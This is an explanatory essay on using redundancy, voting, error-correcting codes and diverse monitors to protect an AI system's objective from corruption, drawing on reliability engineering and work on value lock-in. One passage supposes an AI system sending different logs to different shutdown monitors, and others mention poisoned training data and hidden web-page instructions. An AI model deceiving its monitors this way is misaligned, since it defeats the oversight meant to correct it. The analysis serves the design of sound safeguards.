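# Can redundancy protect an AI system's objectives from corruption?

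## What redundancy is, and where an AI system's objective is held

Redundancy means having more copies, parts or bits than a task needs, so that some can fail without harm. Airliners carry several flight computers, data centres keep several copies of each file, and memory chips store spare bits next to the data. Engineers might also want to use redundancy to protect an AI system's objective, which is whatever people built, trained or told the system to pursue. Corruption of an objective is any unintended change to it, or an error in how people set it, whatever the cause. The checks people put around an AI system can be corrupted too.

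Suppose a company runs one language model on thousands of machines. Each machine holds an identical file of weights, the billions of numbers that were adjusted in training and determine how the model turns input into output. If a stray particle flips a bit on one machine and that copy starts giving odd answers, the company can in principle compare the copies and replace the faulty one with the majority version. Now suppose instead that the company trained the model with a mistaken reward, a scoring rule that favored answers that sounded confident over answers that were right. Every copy would have the same mistake, so comparing them would not reveal it, and adding more machines would not help. The value of redundancy therefore depends on whether the copies fail independently and whether the original was right.

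### Copies, votes and shared mistakes

A replica is an identical copy of a program, a model or a data file, such as a backup of the weights on a second disk. A version is a separately built program or model meant to do the same job as another. For example, two teams might each write software that decides when to shut down a power plant. Design diversity means deliberately making the teams work differently, in the hope that their versions will fail on different inputs. N-version programming means running several versions on the same input and taking the majority output.

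The voter compares outputs and chooses one. In triple modular redundancy, three units do the same computation and the voter passes on the answer that at least two of them share, so 7, 7 and 9 produce 7. Other rules are possible. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, distinguish a voted system, which works if most of its channels work, from a one-out-of-N system, which works if at least one does. Their main example is a plant protection system in which either of two channels can trigger the shutdown. A chatbot with two safety filters, each able to block a message by itself, follows the one-out-of-N rule. It blocks more harmful messages than it would with one filter, but also more harmless ones, because a false alarm from either filter blocks a message.

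Much of the standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is a defect in a part, and a failure is a wrong result that the defect causes. For example, a wrong figure for a rarely used tax bracket in a tax program is a fault. It lies dormant until the program produces the first wrong tax bill, which is a failure. A system can also fail while meeting its specification exactly, because the specification did not describe what people wanted. Avižienis and colleagues call this a specification fault, and note that people may recognise it only from its consequences.

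Voting can hide a failure. If one unit of three fails and the other two keep outvoting it, the output shows no sign of the fault until a second unit fails. Practical designs therefore combine voting with a way to detect that a unit has dropped out.

A common-cause failure happens when several copies or versions fail together for one shared reason, as when three pumps stop because they draw on the same power line. In software the shared reason is often the design. Identical copies contain identical design faults, as Salako and Strigini point out, so whatever makes one copy fail tends to make the others fail as well, and the wrong results may be plausible and consistent enough that nobody recognises them as failures. The usual engineering rule follows from this. Identical units suit physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently, while a design fault that shows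 up every time calls for separate designs. (Some design faults appear only under rare combinations of timing and load. Against those, going back to a saved state and running the same program again can be enough.)

Separately designed programs can also fail on the same inputs, even if the teams that wrote them never communicated, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Error correlation measures how much more or less often two checks fail on the same input than chance would predict. If two filters each miss one harmful message in ten, chance alone would have both miss one in a hundred. If they both miss eight in a hundred, the second filter adds very little, because it catches only two of the ten messages that the first one misses.

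*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines silent data corruption as a processing unit producing incorrect results without any hardware indication. For example, a chip multiplies two numbers, gets the wrong product and raises no alarm. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) list radiation, ageing components and manufacturing defects among its causes in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. A soft error changes a bit without damaging the hardware, so writing the correct value back fixes it.

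The main defence for stored data is an error-correcting code, extra bits that let a computer detect and repair a limited number of changed bits. The most common kind can repair one flipped bit and detect, but not repair, two. Three or more can go undetected. Altenbernd and colleagues note that such a code also does not detect or repair errors that arise during a computation, so if a processor multiplies two numbers incorrectly, a protected memory will preserve the wrong product.

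### Five places to look for an objective

A thermostat's objective is the temperature set on its dial. A large language model's objective might be found in at least five places, and the objectives found there can conflict.

**The written specification.** OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. The latest edition, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), arranges the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. OpenAI's earlier *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and says that its main readers are people. Rewriting a sentence in it does not by itself change a model's weights. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully match the text, because training lags behind revisions, sometimes teaches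 the opposite of what the text asks, and cannot cover every situation. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave wrongly in a new situation.

**The reward function or reward model.** A reward function can be a plain rule, such as one point for a program that passes its tests. Where no rule will do, developers train a reward model, which scores outputs and so stands in for the objective during training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual recipe. People look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one, the reward model learns scores that fit their choices, and developers then train the language model to earn high scores. For a prompt *x*, a preferred output *y* and a rejected output *y′*, the reward model usually learns by minimising

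−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*)),

where *r* is the score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. Nothing in it records why people preferred that answer. If the raters had a weakness for long answers, length will earn points.

The judgments can also come from an AI system guided by written principles, as in Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes reward models as the layer that turns human or AI judgments into a number to train on. A principle can therefore pass through an AI's judgment and then a reward model before it affects the weights, and each step can introduce a small error.

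**The trained weights.** What a network learns to pursue may differ from what its training rewarded. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a toy example in which an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a point for reaching a door. All the doors in training happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for either. Hubinger and colleagues observe that the agent's actions no longer depend on the reward once training is over, so correcting the reward function then has no effect on the agent until it is trained again. A perfect backup of the weights preserves whichever objective the agent learned. Hubinger and colleagues also allow that a trained network may contain no internal objective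 of this sort.

Part of an AI system's objective is held in the instructions it receives at run time. These are ordinary text and can change from one conversation to the next while the model's weights stay the same. For example, a developer may tell a customer-service model to discuss only refunds, and a user may then ask it for a poem. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks such instructions in a "chain of command", with levels of authority for OpenAI, developers and users, and the higher level prevails in a conflict.

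**The monitors and filters around the model.** A monitor is a model or program that watches another system's behaviour for trouble, and a safety filter blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Each contains somebody's decision about what counts as harmful. That decision can be wrong from the start or go wrong later, as the model's own objective can, and the result may be a false alarm or a missed danger.

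### No separate file for the goal

Current language models do not appear to hold their goals in a separate part of the weights that engineers could copy, lock away and compare against the original. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers future AI systems whose goals are cleanly separate from the rest of their thinking, and contrasts them with humans, whose values seem to be spread over many habits and intuitions.

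In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave an open coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, 253 lists of two to four small programming jobs and looked inside it for signs of the next job before the model began writing code for that job. They found these signs in the outputs of 122 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. The heads were spread across layers 28 to 55 of the model's 64. The encoding was abstract enough to work across programming languages. When the researchers transplanted it from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out the same job in C++ up to 96% of the time.

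Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps recomputing the current sub-goal from the task description in the prompt and the code written so far. It cannot simply store this encoding, because a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot pass an internal state forward for more tokens (words or pieces of words) than it has layers left, and the sub-goals in these experiments lasted longer than that. To test their proposal, they replaced what a larger set of 250 heads drew from the task description with material from a different task. The model switched to the other task's next job about 94% of the time. A second test, of how the model tracks its progress, worked only 57% of the time, and the researchers say they have not mapped the whole mechanism.

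For a task like this, the objective is partly in the prompt and partly in the weights that process it. Restoring the weights from a clean backup would not fix an altered prompt.

The same experiments also found some redundancy that nobody had designed. When the 122 heads were cut off from the task description, the model could still largely do the next task because other heads supplied the information. Cutting off 250 heads made performance drop sharply. Networks evidently have some spare capacity for carrying a goal, though how much that helps against real damage is a separate question. The tasks were also short and fully described in the prompt. Broader tendencies such as honesty or caution need no mention in the prompt, and an engineer who wants a backup of them has little choice but to copy the whole network, including any flaws.

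### What can go wrong, and where

Some corruption is physical. Bits can change on a disk or in working memory, and a processor can make arithmetic errors on correct data. People can also corrupt an objective without meaning to, by wording a specification badly, choosing a reward that favours the wrong thing, or using unrepresentative training examples, such as ones in which all the doors are red.

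Drift through learning is slower. A system that keeps learning after release, through further training or notes it keeps for itself, may end up with an objective that nobody chose. The scoring can also shift, since developers may refine the reward model in rounds, using outputs from the updated language model and new human feedback.

Deliberate tampering can imitate any of these. Avižienis and colleagues separate malicious faults planted during development, such as a hidden trapdoor, from attacks on a system in use. For a language model, the counterparts would be poisoned training data and a web page with hidden text that poses as an instruction. Avižienis and colleagues also give the example of an attacker who heats a memory chip with a hairdryer, causing bit errors that open a way past the software's security. Unlike a stray particle, an attacker can target every copy, or the voter.

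| Kind of corruption | Written specification | Reward function or reward model | Trained weights | Run-time instructions | Monitors and filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed bits in storage | Yes, but readers would probably notice | Yes | Yes | Yes, in memory | Yes |
| Wrong arithmetic | No | Yes, as a wrong score | Yes, during training | Only in how the model processes them | Yes, as a wrong verdict |
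| Design or training mistake | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a badly written prompt | Yes |
| Drift through learning | No, people revise it | If developers retrain it | If training continues | If the system keeps its own notes | If developers retrain them |
| Deliberate tampering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

It is harder to tabulate how many copies a single event can reach, because a fault can start in one machine and spread to all of them. When many machines train a model together, each one computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, from its own share of the data, and the machines then combine their gradients into one update. Altenbernd and colleagues cite a warning from ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, that one corrupted gradient can contaminate the update on every machine. All the machines then hold the same damaged weights, so comparing them reveals no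 difference. If the same multiplication error occurred on one of thousands of machines running a finished model, the others could easily outvote it.

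## The mathematics of voting, with and without independent failures

A vote among three units works because two rare events seldom happen together. Suppose that each unit gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, that the units fail independently, and that the voter never makes a mistake. The vote goes wrong if two units fail or if all three do. There are three ways to pick the two that fail, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and all three fail with probability *p*³. The failure rate of the vote is therefore

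3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For *p* = 0.01 this is 0.000298, so if each unit fails once in 100 tries, the vote fails about once in 3,400. Voting reduces the failure rate by a larger factor when the units are more reliable, and at *p* = 0.001 the vote fails about three times in a million. At *p* = 0.5 the vote is no better than a single unit, and at *p* = 0.6 it is worse, failing about 65% of the time.

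The formula counts any two wrong answers as a lost vote, which is correct for yes-or-no questions. When more answers are possible, the wrong ones may differ from one another. If five units return 7, 7, 3, 8 and 9, the correct answer 7 wins with only two votes. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023) show in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* that, with enough voters, this kind of voting can recover from higher error rates than a vote between two options.

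Two units can be safer than three if stopping is harmless. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes pairs that shut a plant down whenever they disagree. Such a pair is unsafe only if both units fail, which at *p* = 0.01 happens with probability 0.0001, a third of the rate for the vote of three. However, the pair disagrees, and so stops the plant, about 2% of the time. An AI system could use a pair like this if it can pause and wait for a person, which an autopilot in mid-flight cannot do.

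### Reliable computation from unreliable parts

The voter is also a part that can fail. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out what happens when it does. If the voter gives the opposite of the majority answer with probability ε, the failure rate becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3*p*² − 2*p*³).

With *p* = 0.01 and a voter that errs once in 1,000 tries, the system's failure probability is about 0.0013, more than four times what it would be with a perfect voter. If the voter is as unreliable as the units, the probability rises to 0.0103, slightly worse than a single unit with no voter. Voting is therefore worthwhile only if the voter is much more reliable than the units, which usually means it must be much simpler.

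Engineers can use three voters in the middle of a computation, one for each of the three units in the next stage, so that a faulty voter affects only one unit. This does not work at the end, because a single part has to deliver the result. As von Neumann observed, a system cannot be more reliable than its last part. If three copies of a language model vote on a command, the last part might be the small program that runs the winning command, and a fault in that program could make it run the wrong command even if the vote was correct.

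Errors also build up over time. Von Neumann considered a memory cell that flips its bit by mistake with probability ε in each cycle. After *s* cycles the cell is right with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^*s*. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 cycles, that is about 57%. If three such cells vote once at the end, the result is still wrong about 40% of the time. If instead a reliable voter compares the cells after every cycle and writes the majority value back into all three, the chance of losing the bit over 1,000 cycles is about 0.3%. Gács (1986) concludes more generally that information held during a computation decays and needs active maintenance.

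Von Neumann wanted to know whether a long computation could be reliable if every part, including the voters, sometimes failed. His first design roughly tripled the hardware for each extra step in the longest chain of operations. For a chain of 160 steps, which he did not think excessive, it needed about 3¹⁶⁰ times as much hardware, a factor larger than the estimated number of electrons in the universe.

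His second design, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of *N* wires, all meant to carry the same bit. If at least 93% of the wires carry a 1, the bundle counts as a 1. If at most 7% do, it counts as a 0, and anything in between is a malfunction. Each logic gate, a part that combines two bits into one, becomes *N* gates working side by side, each taking one wire from each incoming bundle. Errors from both incoming bundles can pass into the output bundle, so if 5% of the wires are wrong in each, nearly 10% may be wrong in the output.

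A restoring stage therefore follows each operation. It shuffles the wires and takes many small votes among them. If each vote is among three wires, a bundle with a fraction α of wrong wires comes out with about 3α² − 2α³, the same formula as for a single vote of three. Ignoring new errors from the voting gates, one round reduces 10% wrong wires to 2.8%, and a second reduces 2.8% to 0.23%. Restoration removes errors faster than the gates add them only if the gates are reliable enough. In the version that von Neumann studied most closely, each gate had to fail less than about 1.07% of the time, and above that threshold no bundle is large enough to make the result reliable.

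Below the threshold, a bundle malfunctions only if a great many wires go wrong at once, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as the bundle grows, roughly as e^(−*cN*) for some constant *c*. In a computation with *m* operations, the chance that any of them malfunctions is at most *m* times as large. To keep the total below a target η, it is enough that

*N* ≥ (1/*c*) ln(*m*/η).

The number of copies of each part therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Doubling the length of the computation adds a fixed number of wires to each bundle. With gates that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 malfunctions in about three in ten billion. A computation a thousand times longer needs only about 3,500 more wires per bundle. Tan and colleagues credit Dobrushin and Ortyukov with making von Neumann's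 argument for this logarithmic growth rigorous.

The number of copies needed at the start is still high. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000 copies of everything to run for eight hours between errors. Increasing the number of copies by a quarter, to 17,500, would make it 1,600 times more reliable.

Later mathematicians found that reliable computation is possible with parts that fail much more often than von Neumann's designs allowed. Tan and colleagues list these results for circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. If gates vote among three inputs, such circuits can compute reliably up to an error rate of one in six. For the two-input gates that von Neumann used, the limit is about 8.9%. Tan and colleagues raise this limit to one in six by adding a third symbol, alongside 0 and 1, that means "error". A gate that receives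 this symbol can ignore it and rely on its other input.

### Codes and checksums

Stored data needs far less redundancy than computation does. Take the four bits 1011. To survive any single flip by copying, a computer must store each bit three times, which takes 12 bits. A Hamming code, named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, needs only seven. It puts the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and fills positions 1, 2 and 4 so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

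- positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The stored word is 0110011. If the bit in position 6 flips, the groups that start at positions 2 and 4 each have an odd number of 1s, while the group that starts at position 1 still has an even number. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, the position of the error, so the computer flips that bit back.

The advantage grows with the length of the data. For 64 bits, seven check bits are enough to repair any single flip, and an eighth lets the computer detect any two. Three full copies would need 128 spare bits, but they can survive several flips if no two hit the same position, while this code can repair only one flip in each word.

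With longer codes, even that advantage disappears. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that a code can make errors as rare as anyone likes while the proportion of spare bits stays fixed. If 1% of bits flip at random, about 9% extra storage is enough in principle, provided the blocks of data are long. Keeping three copies takes 200% extra storage and still leaves about 0.03% of the bits wrong. Reducing that further takes more and more copies.

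A checksum takes even fewer resources, but it only detects changes. A computer calculates a short number from a file, stores it, and later recalculates it to see whether the two match. For example, a very simple checksum might add up a file's digits. If the file contains 7, 2 and 5, the sum is 14. If it later reads 7, 3 and 5, the sum is 15, which shows that something has changed but not which digit is wrong. If two digits have changed and the file reads 7, 3 and 4, the sum is 14 again, so the check misses the error. Real checksums miss far fewer accidental changes. A good 32-bit checksum misses about one in four billion random changes.

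The computer needs another copy to repair the file. A checksum makes two copies nearly as useful as three, because it shows which one is intact. But an attacker who can change both the file and its checksum can make them match, so the checksum has to be stored where the attacker cannot reach it. A checksum also doesn't help if the file was already wrong when the computer calculated the checksum.

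### Units that send different answers to different listeners

The voter in triple modular redundancy receives one answer from each unit. Agreement is harder without a central voter, because a faulty unit may send different answers to different receivers. This can happen when one receiver reads a weak electrical signal as a 1 and another reads it as a 0. Engineers call such a fault Byzantine and often call the faulty unit a liar, even when the fault is accidental.

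Suppose that unit A has a sensor reading, either 0 or 1, and sends it to units B and C, which then compare what they received. The healthy units must end up with the same value, and if A is healthy, it must be A's value. Three units cannot guarantee this if any one of them may be faulty:

- If A is healthy and sends 1 to both, but C is faulty and reports a 0 to B, then B must settle on 1.
- If A is healthy and sends 0 to both, but B is faulty and reports a 1 to C, then C must settle on 0.
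- If A is faulty and sends 1 to B and 0 to C, both pass on what they received. B now has the same messages as in the first case and settles on 1. C has the same messages as in the second and settles on 0. Two healthy units disagree.

Further rounds of messages do not help, because the faulty unit can repeat the same pattern. A fourth unit, D, solves the problem. A sends its reading to B, C and D. Each of them passes the value it received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values it has. If A is faulty, B, C and D all hold the same three values and reach the same result. If D is faulty, B and C each hold two correct values and at most one wrong one.

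In general, tolerating *f* liars takes at least 3*f* + 1 units, so two liars require seven. If 3*f* units were enough, three computers could each simulate *f* units and tolerate one faulty computer, which the argument above rules out. With a reliable voter that everyone shares, 2*f* + 1 units are enough, so two liars require only five. Unforgeable digital signatures also relax the limit, because they let C prove to B what A sent.

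The same limit applies to monitors that must agree on whether to shut down an AI system. If each monitor relies on a log that the AI system sends to it, and the system can send each one a different log, then the system is in A's position. If the AI system or any one monitor may be faulty, two monitors cannot be sure of reaching the same verdict, but three can.

### Two checks that fail together

All the failure rates so far depend on the parts failing independently. Von Neumann gave every part the same chance of error, whatever its inputs and history, and called this assumption unrealistic. He also warned that in a network with feedback, an error can return to the part that made it, so that the error persists and recurs. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) call the idea of building arbitrarily reliable systems from arbitrarily unreliable parts largely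 a mathematical curiosity, because complete independence rarely if ever occurs.

The effect of dependence on two checks is easy to calculate. Let the first check fail with probability *p*₁ and the second with probability *p*₂. Record a 1 whenever a check fails and a 0 otherwise, and let ρ be the correlation between the two records, which is 0 if the failures are independent. The chance that both checks fail is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of the two records, and the covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations. A record of this kind has standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, therefore write the joint failure rate as

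*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two checks each fail 1% of the time and their failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the probability that both fail is 0.0001 + 0.00297, or about 0.0031. That is about 31 times the probability if the failures were independent. A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme, since Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations between about 0.25 and 0.42 for AI models that judged the same claims.

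| Failure rate of each check | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if ρ = 0.3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.037 | 3.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0031 | 31 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0003 | 301 |

The independence assumption is thus most misleading for the best checks. When failures are rare, the rate at which both checks fail is close to ρ*p, so with ρ = 0.3 a second check reduces failures by a factor of only about three, no matter how good the two checks are.

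The chance that a majority vote of three units fails depends on more than the correlation between pairs. Suppose that each unit fails 1% of the time and that failures in every pair have correlation ρ = 0.3. If all shared failures involve all three units, the vote fails with probability 0.0031. If they always involve exactly two, it fails with probability 0.0092, which is hardly better than a single unit. Both probabilities are at least ten times the 0.0003 that independent failures would give.

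Even when the correlation between two checks is unknown, their failure rates limit how often both can fail, because they cannot fail together more often than the better one fails. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of checks that fail 10% and 5% of the time. If the failures were independent, both checks would fail in 0.5% of cases, but the true figure could be as high as 5%. In that worst case, the weaker check adds nothing because it fails every time the better one does. The correlation ρ is still only about 0.69, because two checks with different failure rates cannot have a correlation of 1.

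Lowering the correlation is also not always worthwhile. Suppose a company has two filters that each miss 5% of harmful messages, with ρ = 0.4. About 2.2% of harmful messages get past both. The company then replaces one with a different kind of filter, which lowers ρ to 0.3 but misses 10% of harmful messages. Now about 2.5% get past both. Gorbett and colleagues likewise point out that greater diversity can lose more in accuracy than it gains in independence.

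### Why separately written versions fail on the same inputs

For exact copies of a program that receive the same input in the same state, ρ is 1. Real copies often differ slightly in timing or stored data, which can protect against some design faults. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, on which two loosely synchronised copies of the software survived 82% of the failures that software caused. They also describe an experiment in which researchers retried a failed program with a slightly altered input. Depending on the fault, the program failed again from 0% to 99% of the time.

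Separately written versions of a program generally do not fail independently, although many engineers in the early 1980s hoped they would. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

The model starts from all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification. For each input *x*, let the difficulty θ(*x*) be the proportion of those programs that fail on *x*. An input that every program handles correctly has difficulty 0, and one on which a tenth of the programs fail has difficulty 0.1. The average of θ(*x*) over the inputs that occur in use is *p*, the failure rate of an average program.

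Now pick two versions at random, independently of each other, and give both the same input *x*. Each fails with probability θ(*x*), and because the teams worked separately, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². The overall joint failure rate is the average of θ(*x*)² across inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

P(both fail) = *p*² + Var(θ).

A variance is never negative, so two such versions cannot on average do better than versions that fail independently. They do equally well only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins in conditions picked at random. In one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and in the other 60%. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25, because the conditions affect both coins.

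The gap is much larger if failures are rare and concentrated. Suppose that 1% of inputs each cause 10% of versions to fail, and the other 99% cause no failures. An average version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, 100 times higher. Almost all of that rate comes from the variance in failure probability across inputs, which is 0.000099. If the first version fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the second version has a 10% chance of failing too, instead of the usual 0.1%. This hundredfold increase corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.1 in the earlier formula.

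If these versions failed independently, a vote among three of them would fail about three times in a million. The true rate is 280 in a million. Voting therefore cuts the failure rate of a single version by a factor of less than four, compared with more than 300 if failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they used distributions they thought plausible. In one, no version fails on 98.98% of the inputs, and 10% of versions fail on the hardest inputs, which make up one in 100,000. An average version fails on about two inputs in 10,000. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but with this distribution it takes 17.

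Adding versions can make a vote worse. If 60% of versions fail on an input, a majority vote of three fails 65% of the time and a vote of five fails 68% of the time, and failure becomes almost certain as the panel grows. Similarly, a misleading answer that fools most AI judges will fool a large panel more reliably than it fools a single judge. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure rate is lowest with seven versions and rises after that. They prove that if no input causes more than half of the versions to fail, a majority vote is on average at least as good as a single version.

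These results are averages over all the versions that teams might produce, so any particular pair may share none of its failures or all of them. Still, Knight and Leveson's test of 27 separately written programs supported the central prediction, with failures coinciding far more often than they would if they were independent.

Bishop describes one way the structure of a task can create hard inputs. Suppose two filters block a message if any one of several rules applies, and each has an unrelated bug in its rule about weapons. The bugs matter only for messages that no other rule blocks. If such messages make up 10% of the total, and each bug gives the wrong result for 1% of messages, independently of the other, then each filter fails on 0.1% of messages. Although the bugs are independent, both filters fail on one message in 100,000, ten times as many as if their failures were independent.

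Eckhardt and Lee's model also omits influences that affect both teams while they work, such as a change to the specification. Salako and Strigini extend the model to include these shared influences and show that they add another term to the joint failure rate on each input. For example, suppose two AI models learn from the same dataset, which has a 10% chance of containing bad examples of some kind of request. Each model has a 50% chance of mishandling the request if the dataset contains bad examples and a 1% chance if it doesn't, so its overall chance of mishandling the request is 5.9%. If the two models failed independently, both would mishandle the request about 0.35% of the time, but the true rate is about 2.5%, roughly seven times as high.

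Communication between teams can still be worthwhile. If one team finds a mistake in the specification and everyone corrects it, every version improves, and this may outweigh any added correlation. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing gave a similar reason for not using separately written software on its 777 aircraft. Keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps guard against mistakes in the requirements. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which testing makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

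### How different methods can beat independence

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to versions built by different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A(*x*) for the first and θ_B(*x*) for the second. If the teams work in isolation, then as Salako and Strigini set out, the joint failure rate is

P(both fail) = *p*_A*p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

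Suppose that half of all messages are long and half are short. Method A produces filters that fail on 1.9% of long messages and 0.1% of short ones, and method B produces filters with the opposite pattern. Either kind of filter fails on 1% of messages overall. Two filters built by method A both fail with probability 0.000181, compared with 0.0001 if their failures were independent. With one filter of each kind, the probability that both fail is 0.000019, about a fifth of the probability under independence.

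The joint failure rate can be zero while both versions contain faults. For every input that occurs, at least one of the two methods must have zero difficulty. Bishop found an example in programs for a reactor protection system. A faulty function in one program always produced a 1 when it was wrong, and the corresponding function in the other always produced a 0. The first could be wrong only when the right answer was 0, and the second only when it was 1, so they never failed together.

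Using different methods helps only if the methods differ in which inputs are hard for them. If two teams use different programming languages but both misread the same ambiguous sentence in the specification, the covariance may well be positive. Some inputs may be hard for every method, such as a situation that the specification does not mention. Similarly, if every monitor of an AI system's objective relies on a specification that contains a mistake, the inputs affected by that mistake are hard for all of the monitors.

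It is also difficult to show that two versions rarely fail together. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. By the same reasoning, a rate below one in a million takes about 4.6 million. Assuming independence is tempting because it greatly reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose that a system has three versions, any one of which can prevent an accident. Showing that each fails less than once in 100 times takes about 460 tests per version. If the versions failed independently, multiplying the three rates would give a failure rate for the whole system below one in a million. Without independence, the same tests support only the claim that the system fails less than once in 100 times.

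## The argument that an objective can be preserved as data

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the reliability of error-corrected storage to argue that future AI systems could preserve almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim only that such preservation is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable, and they warn that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe.

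### From values to files, and from files to many sites

The first step is to get values into a form that a computer can store. Written text captures them poorly. For example, the Bible's writers recorded too little of their views for anyone now to work out what they would have thought about the dilemmas that new technologies create. If scientists learn to emulate a human brain on a computer, an institution could preserve much more by saving its founder's emulated mind, and could ask it for an opinion centuries later. Without brain emulation, an AI system could spend a long time discussing edge cases with the founders and then serve as the record of what they meant.

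Either way the result is a very large file, which error-correcting codes can protect like any other. Running a stored mind also takes computation, and for that Finnveden and colleagues rely on von Neumann's theorem that the hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. They say the data must consist of discrete numbers, as it does in nearly all of today's AI systems, and errors must be independent. They consider independence a fair assumption for small hardware errors but not for larger events, such as a meteor hitting a computer and damaging every bit at once.

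Keeping copies in distant places protects the file against larger events. Suppose that ten data centres each hold a copy, that each has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and that the survivors replace any lost copies at the end of the year. If the disasters are independent, the chance of losing all ten copies in the same year is 10⁻²⁰. Even over a billion years, the chance of losing the file is about one in 100 billion. But if a worldwide disaster destroys every site once in 100,000 years on average, the file will almost certainly be lost within a million years, however many sites there are.

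So only a global catastrophe or intelligent action could erase the values. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural catastrophes pose an existential risk to humanity of about one in 10,000 this century. If that rate stayed constant, the risk over a million years would be about 63%. But they expect an AI civilisation to be much tougher. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people everywhere mainly because the dust can block sunlight for years, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until it cleared.

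To defend against intelligent attackers, they imagine an institution with uncontested military and economic power, whose AI systems do all the essential work and watch anyone who might become a threat. Apart from alien civilisations, they are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a hack might do worldwide damage if power is centralised enough. This would be a common-cause failure, because data centres on different continents do not fail independently if they all run software with the same security hole.

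### Storing an objective and interpreting it

Finnveden and colleagues call the storage part of their argument solid. They are less sure that AI systems would go on acting on the stored values, because error correction "does not protect against unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". Suppose an institution's founding file contains the rule "one citizen, one vote". A thousand years later every bit of the file is intact, but people can now make digital copies of themselves. Somebody has to decide whether a copy counts as a citizen, because error correction can preserve the rule but can't settle how it applies.

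An objective is easiest to preserve when the AI system has a separate, explicit utility function, which is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number according to how desirable it is. The system can learn new facts and skills without changing the function, and engineers can protect the function like any other file. But the function has to refer to concepts such as "citizen", and the system's concepts may change as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues describe such changes as an especially difficult source of drift.

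In the hard case, which current language models resemble more closely, values and knowledge are mixed together in the same network, so learning something new could shift the values. Developers can easily restore a finished model with fixed weights by starting every conversation from the same file, but this offers less protection once the system keeps learning.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequent resets for the hard case. An AI system with a routine job would return to a thoroughly tested state at regular intervals. For a difficult ruling, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original mind, tell it only what it needed to know and ask for its judgment. The fresh copy would have had no earlier chance to drift. However, a copy started after ten thousand years would have a lot to learn before it could understand a dispute, and whoever wrote the briefing could sway the verdict.

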